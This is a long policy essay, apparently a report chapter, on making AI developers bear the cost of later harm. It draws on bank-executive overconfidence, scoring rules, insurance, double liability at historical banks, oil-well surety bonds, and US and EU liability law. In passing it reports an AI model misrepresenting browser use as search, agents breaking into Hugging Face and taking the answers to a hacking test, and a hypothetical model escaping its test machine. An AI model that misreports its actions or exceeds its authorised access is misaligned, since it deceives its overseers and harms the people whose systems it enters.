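Some people are more prone to this kind of mistake than others. In *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (2016), Lin and three colleagues describe overconfident chief executives as those who overestimate how precise their knowledge of the future is and how likely good outcomes are. The researchers identified such executives at listed US banks from 1994 to 2009 by whether they kept valuable share options instead of cashing them in, which suggests a strong belief that the share price will rise.

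Outside crisis years, banks with overconfident chief executives increased their lending by about 15% a year, compared with 10.4% at other banks. In crisis years, 10.4% of the banks with overconfident chief executives failed, compared with 4.2% of the others. Banks that had an overconfident chief executive in 1997, before the Russian financial crisis, were still likely to have one before 2007, despite their heavy losses in 1998. If those losses didn't change whom the banks put in charge, the threat of a clawback probably wouldn't either.

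But the result depends on how researchers measure confidence. Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2017) judged it by how much money US banks set aside for bad loans. On that measure, moderately confident banks, rather than the most confident ones, increased their risk-taking most before 2007 and lost most in the crash.

### Penalties as a reason to test

Incentives can also shape beliefs. People who earn a bonus for closing a deal have little reason to look for its flaws, and may convince themselves it has none. Cheng and colleagues note that their results fit this possibility. If so, a later penalty could improve both beliefs and behaviour by giving people a reason to look for flaws.

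A later penalty gives people a reason to test for danger only if they have some doubt about the risk. Suppose the AI company's managers think there is a 10% chance that the system has a flaw that makes an accident 3% likely, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. Their overall estimate of the risk is 0.3%, which makes the expected penalty $3 million, so they would still refuse to buy the $10 million safeguard for every release. But a test that revealed the flaw would let them buy the safeguard only when they needed it. One time in ten, they would spend $10 million to avoid an expected penalty of $30 million, so the test is worth up to $2 million to them. Managers who feel certain that the risk is exactly 0.3% would pay nothing for the test.

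### Charging for the risk in advance

A regulator can avoid relying on the managers' beliefs by making the company pay beforehand, at a price set by someone else. An insurer that puts the risk at 3% will charge at least $30 million to cover a $1 billion penalty, and the company has to pay that even if its managers put the expected penalty at $3 million. If the insurer waives the premium for companies that install the $10 million safeguard, the managers will install it to save money, whatever they think of the danger.

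The discount for safety precautions is essential, because a flat premium might discourage the company from releasing the system at all but gives it no reason to make the system safer. Insurance also shifts the $1 billion penalty from the company to the insurer, which can make managers less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. Cover has to be compulsory, since managers who think the premium is ten times too high will not buy it voluntarily.

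Managers who believe their system is safe will discount the chance of forfeiting a deposit, as they would any later penalty, but they cannot ignore the cost of tying up the money from the start. If the company pays 8% a year for capital and the deposit earns 4%, a $1 billion deposit costs $40 million a year. When an outside assessor sets larger deposits for riskier systems, that cost depends on the assessor's estimate of the risk rather than the managers'.

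Banks already pay such a charge for deposit insurance. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention a model in which the insurer bases each bank's premium partly on how the bank pays its chief executive, so shareholders would pay for a risky bonus scheme before any loss appeared. They cite research suggesting that actual premiums had not reflected the risks of individual banks.

The benefit then depends on whether the outsider's estimate is better than the company's. An outsider has less at stake in the release, but also knows less about the system and can share a widespread mistake, as the lawyers and equity analysts did when they too were buying houses in 2005. Whether insurers can cover AI risks on this scale is a separate problem.

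### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays or charges forecasters according to how close their stated probabilities come to what happens. Under the quadratic rule, scaled to a maximum of $1 billion, a company that states a probability p of an accident owes:

- $1 billion × (1 − p)² if the accident happens;
- $1 billion × p² if it does not.

If the true probability is q, the average charge is $1 billion × [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²]. The company's stated probability, p, affects only the second term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. A company that wants to pay as little as possible should therefore state the probability it believes.

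For rare events, however, the reward for accuracy is tiny. A company that states a probability of 0.3% when the true figure is 3% is off by 0.027, which is 0.000729 when squared. The mistake costs it about $0.73 million on average, much less than it might lose by delaying a release.

The logarithmic rule is much harsher on this kind of error. It charges a fixed sum multiplied by −ln(the probability the company gave to what happened). In the table, that sum is $361 million, chosen so that a company stating 50% owes the same under both rules.

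| Rule and stated risk | Charge after an accident | Charge if there is none | Average charge at a true risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, 3% | $941 million | $0.9 million | $29.1 million |
| Quadratic, 0.3% | $994 million | $0.009 million | $29.8 million |
| Logarithmic, 3% | $1,265 million | $11.0 million | $48.6 million |
| Logarithmic, 0.3% | $2,095 million | $1.1 million | $63.9 million |

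Understating the risk now costs $15.3 million on average, about 21 times as much as under the quadratic rule. The charge also has no upper limit. A company that stated a risk of one in a million would owe about $5 billion after an accident, and one that stated a risk of zero would owe an infinite amount.

No company can pay an infinite amount, and any limit on what it can pay again gives it a reason to understate its risk. A company with $2 billion would lose everything after an accident whether it had stated a risk of 0.3% or zero. If there is no accident, it pays less if it stated zero. So it does best to state zero, even if it believes the risk is 0.3%.

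Scoring rules have two further limits as a deterrent. They reward companies for stating what they believe, so managers who believe the risk is 0.3% will state 0.3% and expect to do well. They also penalize bad forecasts rather than harm, so a company that says an accident is certain and then causes one owes nothing under either rule. A scoring rule could therefore only supplement liability for the damage.

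An insurer could charge more to companies whose forecasts tend to be wrong over a long record, but for serious accidents that record would take far too long to build. If the true risk is 3% per release, it takes about 100 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one accident. After each release without an accident, a company that stated a 0.3% risk also pays less than one that correctly stated 3%.

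### Overconfident developers and overconfident models

Researchers also call a language model overconfident when it gives wrong answers with high certainty. If a model gives 1,000 answers and reports 95% confidence in each, about 50 should be wrong. If 200 are wrong, the model is overconfident, and anyone with a set of test questions can measure by how much.

A developer's overconfidence about safety is different from a model's overconfidence in its answers. A company might release an overconfident model but say plainly that it is often wrong. Another might release a model whose stated confidence perfectly matches its accuracy, yet badly underestimate how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

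A financial penalty can be matched fairly closely to a model's errors because there are so many to count. If a company advertises that answers marked 95% certain are right 95% of the time, it could forfeit money in proportion to the shortfall. The penalty would still fall on the company, for overstating the model's accuracy.

A claim that disaster is very unlikely is much harder to penalise fairly. Suppose half the companies that state a risk of 0.3% are right and the other half face a risk of 3%. After one release without an accident, the chance that a given company is overconfident falls only from 50% to 49%. An accident would instead raise it to 91%. That is strong evidence, but it comes too late to prevent the harm, and about one in eleven of the companies paying the penalty would have stated the risk correctly. A penalty triggered by harm is therefore only indirectly a penalty for overconfidence.

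### How developers' estimates have held up

The best recent test covers ordinary misbehaviour, which is common enough to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had OpenAI's unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these forecasts with the model's behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

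The typical forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was fairly close. The median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

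Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a logarithmic rule. On the scales in the table above, that error on a single reply would cost about $264,000 more than an exact forecast under the logarithmic rule, and $112 more under the quadratic one. Overall, their forecasts scored no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, which are the cases that matter most for a decision to release.

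An insurer or other outsider would have to work without OpenAI's private conversations. When the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is accurate enough to roughly price the risk of common failures. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the accidents that would justify a $1 billion penalty are probably rarer than that.

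Most developers publish nothing that anyone could check this way. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 model cards (documents that describe a model to its users) that had a section on risk. About 85% of the cards contained no substantive information about risk. A sample this large must consist mostly of small developers' models, so it is weak evidence about the largest companies.

Anthropic publishes risk assessments, but it has stated its conclusions about the gravest risks in words rather than numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's assessment that the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by the model is "very low, but higher than for previous models". We can't apply a scoring rule to this assessment because "very low" could mean 1% or 0.01%.

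Outsiders can still judge whether the evidence supports such a claim without waiting for an accident. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may have been right, but a company that claims more safety than its evidence supports is overconfident even if no accident follows.

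According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has since revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", because it had not considered the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. An insurer who priced only the risks on Anthropic's list would also have missed this route to harm, and a scoring rule could not have been applied because there was no forecast of that risk to score.

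## Evidence from liable shareholders and posted bonds

Companies take fewer risks when the people they might harm can claim more of the owners' wealth, or when an outsider must vouch for them before they start work. The evidence comes from American banks of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and from industries whose pollution can take years to be discovered. It is stronger than the evidence on bankers' bonuses because several changes in the law exposed some owners to losses but not others in nearly the same position.

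### Double liability at American banks

Under limited liability, the owners of a failed company lose only what they invested. Most American bank shareholders instead had *double liability* from the 1860s until the 1930s. Someone whose shares had a face value of $10,000 could lose the shares and then owe up to $10,000 more.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) explains how this worked at national banks. When one became insolvent, its federal regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, took it over and sold its assets. If the sale raised too little to repay depositors and other creditors, the Comptroller charged the shareholders for the shortfall in proportion to their holdings. At a bank with $100,000 of capital and a shortfall of $30,000, a shareholder with $10,000 in shares would owe $3,000.

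Double liability took money from a bank's owners, whether or not they worked there, and gave it to the people the bank could not repay, whereas a clawback returns pay to the bank.

Collecting the money was hard. Between 1870 and 1879 the Comptroller charged shareholders $6.8 million and eventually collected 41% of it, according to figures that Koudijs and colleagues take from the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller. Some shareholders were insolvent themselves, and others had found ways to avoid collection. Shareholders could also try to sell their stock before the bank failed. The courts treated such a sale as void if the seller knew the bank was insolvent, but a shareholder who only suspected trouble had a better chance of escaping liability. Bank examiners therefore looked at how rich the shareholders were. One reported that every shareholder of a bank in Danville, Vermont,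 was worth at least three times the face value of their stock.

Some state-chartered banks had ordinary limited liability, so researchers can compare the two systems. Koudijs and colleagues review several such studies. Benjamin Esty examined 84 banks in three states between 1910 and 1915, and his results suggest that those with limited liability held riskier assets. Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson found that limited-liability banks also borrowed more. Richard Grossman found that banks in limited-liability states failed more often, except in periods of widespread financial distress. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues, however, found more failures among limited-liability banks even during the Great Depression. The findings conflict on whether double liability still helped in a general crisis, but all the studies associate it with safer banks in some respect.

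Double liability may also explain why managers' shareholdings seem to have had opposite effects in different crises. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse in 2007 and 2008. In the crisis of 1893, banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more of the shares. Koudijs and colleagues point out that banks in the 1890s borrowed less and that their shareholders had double liability. Managers in 1893 could therefore lose more than their shares were worth.

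The rule may also have affected who owned banks. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* reports that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings. A few large owners have more reason to watch managers than many small ones do, but creditors then depend on those few owners being able to pay.

### Bankers whose wives' wealth was out of reach

States that chose double liability may have differed in other ways from states that did not. Koudijs and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing national banks in the same state, and often the same county. These banks all had double liability, but their presidents had different amounts of household wealth at stake.

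Under the old common law, a wife's movable property became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it, along with the income from her land. Between 1844 and 1862, the six New England states passed Married Women's Property Acts, which protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The acts applied only to new marriages, so a banker whose bank failed could lose his wife's fortune only if he had married before his state's act passed.

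Suppose two households each own $60,000, half of it from the wife's family, and each husband puts his own $30,000 into shares in the bank he runs. If both banks fail with large debts, both men lose their shares and owe up to $30,000 more. The man who married earlier has to pay this out of his wife's $30,000, which can leave the household with nothing. The other man has nothing left in his own name, and creditors can't take his wife's $30,000, so the household keeps it.

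Koudijs and colleagues searched marriage and census records for the 687 men who were presidents of national banks in New England between 1867 and 1873, and found 546 of them. These presidents usually controlled their banks. They earned a flat salary with no bonus, and in the cases with surviving records they owned 20% of the shares on average. The government did not insure deposits or bail out banks, so neither insurance nor bailouts could obscure the effect of a president's own liability.

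The table compares banks in the same county, adjusting for town size. A "protected" president is one who married after his state's act.

| Measure | Average for all banks | Difference at banks with a protected president |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per dollar of capital, 1867–1873 | $1.34 (in 1873) | 9 cents more |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | 4 points more |
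| Mortgages, which national banks could not lawfully make, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | 3 points more |
| Total earnings from 1873 to 1878, as a share of 1873 capital | 26% | 4 points less |
| Change in deposits, 1873–1878 | Up about 1% | About 12% lower |
| Change in loans, 1873–1878 | Down about 10% | About 8% lower |

Banks with protected presidents took more risk before the Panic of 1873 and did worse in the depression that followed. Before the panic, they reported no more overdue loans than other banks but wrote off fewer of them. Writing off a bad loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, so a president who delayed the write-off could keep collecting dividends while the eventual loss grew.

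The effects on borrowing and later performance were strongest where the wife's family had been rich compared with the husband's, which supports the explanation that her protected fortune caused them. Controlling for the extra borrowing before the panic reduced the differences in later performance by only 6% to 13%, so the choice of loans and the handling of the crisis probably mattered more.

Protected presidents were about ten years younger on average, and 45% had remarried after a wife's death, compared with 11% of the others. The differences between their banks persist when the researchers compare men of similar age who first married at similar ages, although the evidence on unlawful loans becomes weaker. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that future bankers had postponed their weddings until an act passed. Banks that already borrowed heavily were slightly more likely to appoint a protected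 president, but the difference was not statistically significant. Widowers who remarry may still differ from other men in ways that a census doesn't record.

Elijah Drew remarried in 1855, just after the Massachusetts act, and founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872. His wife inherited $250,000 the next year. Drew passed off loans on speculative Texas property as ordinary business lending, and ignored an examiner who advised him to stop paying dividends. When the bank collapsed in 1877, the Comptroller had a claim of $140,000 against him and recovered none of it. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank, but withdrew the offer once she learned the size of the losses.

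More cautious bankers might have lent too little to local businesses. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues looked at whether 912 manufacturers had adopted steam power, which required a large investment up front. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but the share of that capital controlled by protected presidents made no difference. This is a narrow test of whether liability discouraged useful investment, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

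Liability cannot deter someone who sees no danger, so at least some of these presidents must have taken the risk of failure seriously. They also owned large stakes in the banks they ran. Making the distant shareholders of a modern company liable might change its decisions less, because those shareholders would first have to influence its managers.

### Leaving the hazard with a smaller company

A company can similarly shield its wealth by leaving dangerous work to another company with few assets. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court could order.

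Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $100,000 safeguard would remove the danger. An owner with $50 million of assets would buy the safeguard, because it saves an expected $500,000. A company with only $2 million of assets would not buy it, because the company can lose at most $2 million and the safeguard therefore saves it an expected $20,000.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that companies are most tempted to move dangerous work to small firms when the harm is both large and slow to appear. If workers fall ill many years after exposure to a dangerous substance, their employer has had time to hand the work to a small firm, which may have closed by the time anyone sues. They linked changes in US liability rules in the early 1970s to a rise in the number of small companies entering hazardous industries.

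In *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, the economist Judson Boomhower (2015) considers such comparisons weak evidence because different industries, and firms of different sizes, also differ in ways the data don't record, such as experience and skill. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across US states and finds that strict liability, under which a polluter pays whether or not it was careless, made releases rarer and less severe. But this result appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that releases influenced which states adopted strict liability. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow.

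Better records now exist for oil and gas wells, which must be plugged at the end of their lives to prevent leaks. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of sales of US wells between 1992 and 2023. Owners tended to sell wells as revenue declined, and the least valuable wells were especially likely to go to companies worth little. According to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

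These sales may happen because small companies can run old wells more cheaply than large ones, rather than because sellers want to escape liability. Consistent with this, wells that passed to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But buyers with few assets also left more idle wells unplugged, so lower running costs cannot be the whole explanation.

A large company can protect most of its wealth from the liabilities of a hazardous business by placing that business in a subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling strengthened protection for some parents but not others. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared the two groups' subsidiaries before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents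 had gained protection, relative to the other subsidiaries.

The subsidiaries polluted more mainly because they invested less in preventing pollution, not because they produced more. In *Discussion*, a commentary on a draft of the study, Sussman (2019) reports that pollution-reducing changes to production fell by 15% to 17%. The study measures emissions, not the harm they caused. Even so, the companies cut back on prevention when the parent's money moved out of reach, as the example of the $2 million company would suggest.

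Another court decision, a 2008 ruling involving the company Apex Oil, pushed in the opposite direction by making it harder for bankrupt companies to shed some of their clean-up duties. Lenders could then expect to get less back from such companies, so they had a reason to press for lower pollution before a bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that borrowing became more expensive for companies that released the chemicals in question and were close to bankruptcy, and that these companies then polluted less. Lenders were charging them for the risk in advance through higher interest rates.

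### How a surety prices a bond

Lenders care about clean-up costs only when those costs threaten their loans. A regulator can use a *surety bond* to give an outsider a direct stake in the clean-up. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the regulator up to a fixed amount, the bond's face value, if a business fails to meet its obligations. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety then demands the money back from the business. It therefore loses money only if the business causes a claim and cannot repay it, so it has to judge the business's finances as well as its safety record.

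Leaving profit aside, a surety needs to charge roughly:

annual premium = chance of a claim × (payment − collateral) + running costs

Suppose an oil producer needs a $25,000 bond and has few assets the surety could recover. If the surety estimates a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount, its expected loss is $250. It adds $250 for running costs and charges $500, or 2% of the face value. If it estimates the chance at 14%, the expected loss is $3,500 and the premium is $3,750, or 15%. It might instead ask the producer for $10,000 as collateral, which would cut the premium to $2,350, but the producer could no longer use that money in its business.

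Boomhower reports that sureties typically charged oil and gas producers in Texas 1% to 2.5% of a bond's face value a year, but more than 10% to 15% for firms with weak finances or poor safety records, and sometimes demanded collateral too. Sureties could check each producer's past violations in the state regulator's records, but nobody has comparable records for the rare accidents that a bond for AI developers would need to cover.

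As with insurance, the premium rewards care only if the surety can see how carefully the business operates. If it can see only the business's assets and past record, the premium works more like an entry fee. The surety also has no financial interest in damage beyond the bond's face value, since on a $25,000 bond it can lose at most $25,000, whether the damage is $30,000 or $30 million.

### Texas oil and gas producers

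Texas provides the best evidence on what compulsory bonds do. From 1991 the state required bonds from oil and gas producers, but those with a clean record could instead pay a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year, and most did. In June 2001 the legislature abolished that option. Each producer then had to obtain a bond when it renewed its annual licence in the twelve months from March 2002. Renewal months depended on when a firm had first registered, so some firms needed a bond almost a year before otherwise similar ones. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this staggered start to measure the effects of the bond requirement.

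The bond requirement drove many small producers out of business but had no visible effect on large ones. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, gives the share of producers that left the industry each year (March to February).

| Producers by output | Year before the rollout | Rollout year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
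| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points overall. A comparison with Louisiana, which made no such change, gives 7.5 points. Exits then fell below their earlier level, so some firms may have left only a little sooner than they otherwise would have.

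The firms that left were worse risks than those that stayed. In the 2015 version of the study, they had broken water-protection rules 42% more often per well. For 22% of them, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed. Other operators acquired 88% of their leases. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their output by about 5% once they had a bond.

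The environmental record improved at the same time:

- Firms leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%.
- Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when measured against Louisiana.

These results are less secure than the finding on exits. Accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the change with several years after it, and something else could have changed in that time. But the other rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and do not offer an obvious alternative explanation. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) also notes that violations fell among small drillers and not large ones, and small drillers are the ones a bond requirement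 should have affected.

The figure for blowouts is the most doubtful, because blowouts dropped sharply when the law passed in 2001, months before any firm needed a bond under it. Drillers may have been improving their records to get a better price on their bonds, or the drop may have had another cause.

The bonds' large effects are surprising because the bonds were small. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, but a bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars. The requirement therefore added very little to the money that victims could reach. In the New England banks, by contrast, only reachable wealth differed. No outsider priced the risk, and the presidents paid nothing in advance.

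Advance payment cannot explain much of the effect on sound producers either, since a 2% premium on a $25,000 bond is only $500 a year. For a very small firm with a bad record, a premium of several thousand dollars plus collateral could force it to shut down. The smallest fifth of producers earned about $27,000 a year or less.

But the departure of the worst firms explains only a small part of the improvement. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 19% across all firms and by 16% among those that stayed throughout, while blowouts fell by 67% and 62% respectively. For the firms that stayed, the main incentive was probably the need to get another bond. They could not renew their licence without one, and a surety that had paid a claim or seen a run of violations could raise its price or refuse. If so, the sureties' screening reduced violations and blowouts more than the money they had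 promised to pay did. The data are not enough to tell, because the premiums and the screening were introduced together.

### Why required bonds are often too small

The federal government still accepts bonds that cover only a fraction of the likely clean-up cost. A company drilling on federal land can cover all its wells in a state with a single bond of at least $500,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that monitors public spending, puts the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the land around it at $71,000. The minimum bond therefore pays for about seven wells, which is 7% of the cost for a company with 100. The government can demand more from companies that have a history of violations or unusually high clean-up costs.

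One reason for such gaps is that governments set bonds in dollars and then don't update them. As late as 2015, the federal minimum had not changed since 1960, despite inflation. Another reason is *blanket bonds*, which cover many sites for one sum. Texas set its basic rate at $2 for each foot of a well's depth, which matched the regulator's estimate of the cost of plugging. But a company with more than 100 wells could post a blanket bond of $250,000 instead. For 1,000 wells of average depth, that was about 4% of the estimated cost. *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania* (Weber, 2021) recommends that the state review its bond amounts every two years and stop using blanket bonds and caps.

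Producers also resist larger bonds. When Texas introduced its requirement, one newspaper column warned that it could put thousands of small family businesses out of work. Collateral does tie up money, and a very large bond could exclude a careful company with little cash. Boomhower doubts that this happened in Texas, where the bonds were far below the possible damage. He argues that somewhat larger bonds would probably have been worthwhile, since the existing ones had brought large environmental gains with little loss of output.

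When a bonded company fails, a small bond can leave much of its cleanup cost uncovered. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The drilling companies had bought $281 million of bonds but estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion. Cleaning up all of the more than 57,000 wells they controlled could cost as much as $10.3 billion. Taxpayers pay much of the cost of plugging wells that nobody else will plug, and Congress set aside $4.7 billion for this work in the 2021 infrastructure act.

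## What AI developers owe for later harm under current law and bills

What an AI developer owes when its system harms someone is not yet as clear as what a surety guarantees for an oil well, which is that the owner will plug it. In the US, a person injured years after a model's release can sue, but must usually prove that the developer was careless or the model was defective, and that this caused the injury. New EU rules make parts of such a claim easier to prove for products marketed after 9 December 2026. Several American proposals would go further and drop the need to prove carelessness, but Congress has passed none of them.

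### What a victim has to prove in the United States

American injury law is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. The most general claim is *negligence*. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen.

Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. The AI company in the earlier example turned down a $10 million safeguard against a 3% chance of a $1 billion accident. The safeguard would have prevented $30 million of expected harm, so leaving it out was careless. The managers sincerely believed the chance was 0.3%, but that does not excuse them if a reasonable developer would have known better. If every competent developer would also have estimated 0.3%, however, the safeguard would have seemed worth only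 $3 million, and the company would probably owe nothing. Negligence law therefore does not penalise a company for overconfidence that its whole industry shares.

*Product liability* makes the seller of a defective product pay the people it injures, including bystanders. In many states, someone who claims the design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. For an AI model, that could be a filter that a competitor already used. The victim can also argue that the warnings were inadequate. Lawyers often call this strict liability because it depends on the product rather than the company's conduct, but in practice, comparing a design with its alternatives comes close to asking whether the company was careless. Courts have traditionally treated much software as a service or as information, which these rules don't cover.

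A stricter rule applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where the company pays for harm even if it took every precaution. The law professor Deven Desai argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that this rule probably fits some AI. Desai starts from an 1868 English case, which held that anyone who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the damage. A model that breaks out of the isolated computer where its developer is testing it looks similar to such an escape. Porcaro (2026) made a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

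The rule has limits that may exclude most AI harm. As Desai notes, it doesn't cover activities in common use, which helps a claim about an escaped test model but hurts one about a popular chatbot. American courts have also mostly confined it to physical injury and property damage. That may exclude the Hugging Face incident, since the only thing the agents are known to have taken was the answers to a test of hacking skill.

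Under all three rules the victim must still prove causation, and someone harmed by an agent may not know whose agent it was. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If a developer can take that long to recognise its own agents, a small business hacked by one has little chance of identifying the developer without help.

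### Chatbot cases so far

In the best-known American case, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with Character.AI's chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court decided whether the app's design was defective or caused the death.

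*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists a bankruptcy filing by Character.AI among the news of October 2026. Later claimants may therefore collect little even if they win.

Courts and tribunals elsewhere have ruled against companies over AI answers given to the public. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its website chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves.

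These rulings make it hard for a company to disown what its chatbot tells people. They don't settle how to divide liability when one company trains a model and another sells a service built on it, because Air Canada was the only defendant in its case and Google both built and ran its summary tool.

### Dividing the blame

Suppose a start-up sells a medical advice app built on a large developer's model, and the app's bad advice injures a patient. A court sets damages at $10 million and assigns 70% of the blame to the start-up, which changed the model's safety settings, and 30% to the developer. By then the start-up is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient gets $3 million. Under *joint and several* liability, the patient can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which then has a worthless claim against the start-up.

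Courts have given companies little guidance on what those percentages should be. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), the researcher Ben Hayum says it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. If a user deliberately commits a crime with a model's help, the developer can also argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. That defence is weaker if the developer could foresee the crime. Public warnings make it easier to show that the developer could, and Desai points out that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public described its models' risks over many pages.

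Suing also gets harder as time passes. An injured person usually has two or three years to sue, and in many states that period starts only when they discover the injury or could have discovered it. Some states also bar product claims a fixed number of years after the sale, often ten or twelve, even if nobody has been hurt yet. If a model released in 2027 injured someone in 2034, the victim would want the conversation logs, the safety tests and the model itself as evidence. But a company normally has to preserve such evidence only once it expects a lawsuit, so it may have lawfully deleted all three by then.

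### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace one from 1985. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online.

The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer remains responsible for the updates it supplies and for failing to supply those needed for safety.

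The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect.

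Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This shifts some of the burden of not understanding a model from the person it injured to the company that built it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive gives victims three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear. The table applies these limits to a system marketed in the EU on 1 March 2027 and never substantially changed.

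| What happens | Latest time to sue |
|---|---|
| An accident in 2030, whose cause the victim learns at once | 2033 |
| An accident in 2030, whose cause the victim learns in late 2035 | 1 March 2037, when the ten years run out |
| Bad dosing advice in 2030 causes a disease that the victim discovers in 2040 | 2043 |
| An accident in 2038 | Already too late |

The 25-year limit thus helps only when the injury itself, such as a disease, is slow to appear. If a fault lies hidden in a system for eleven years and then injures someone immediately, the victim has no claim under the directive. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so developers who update their systems frequently may stay exposed to claims for longer.

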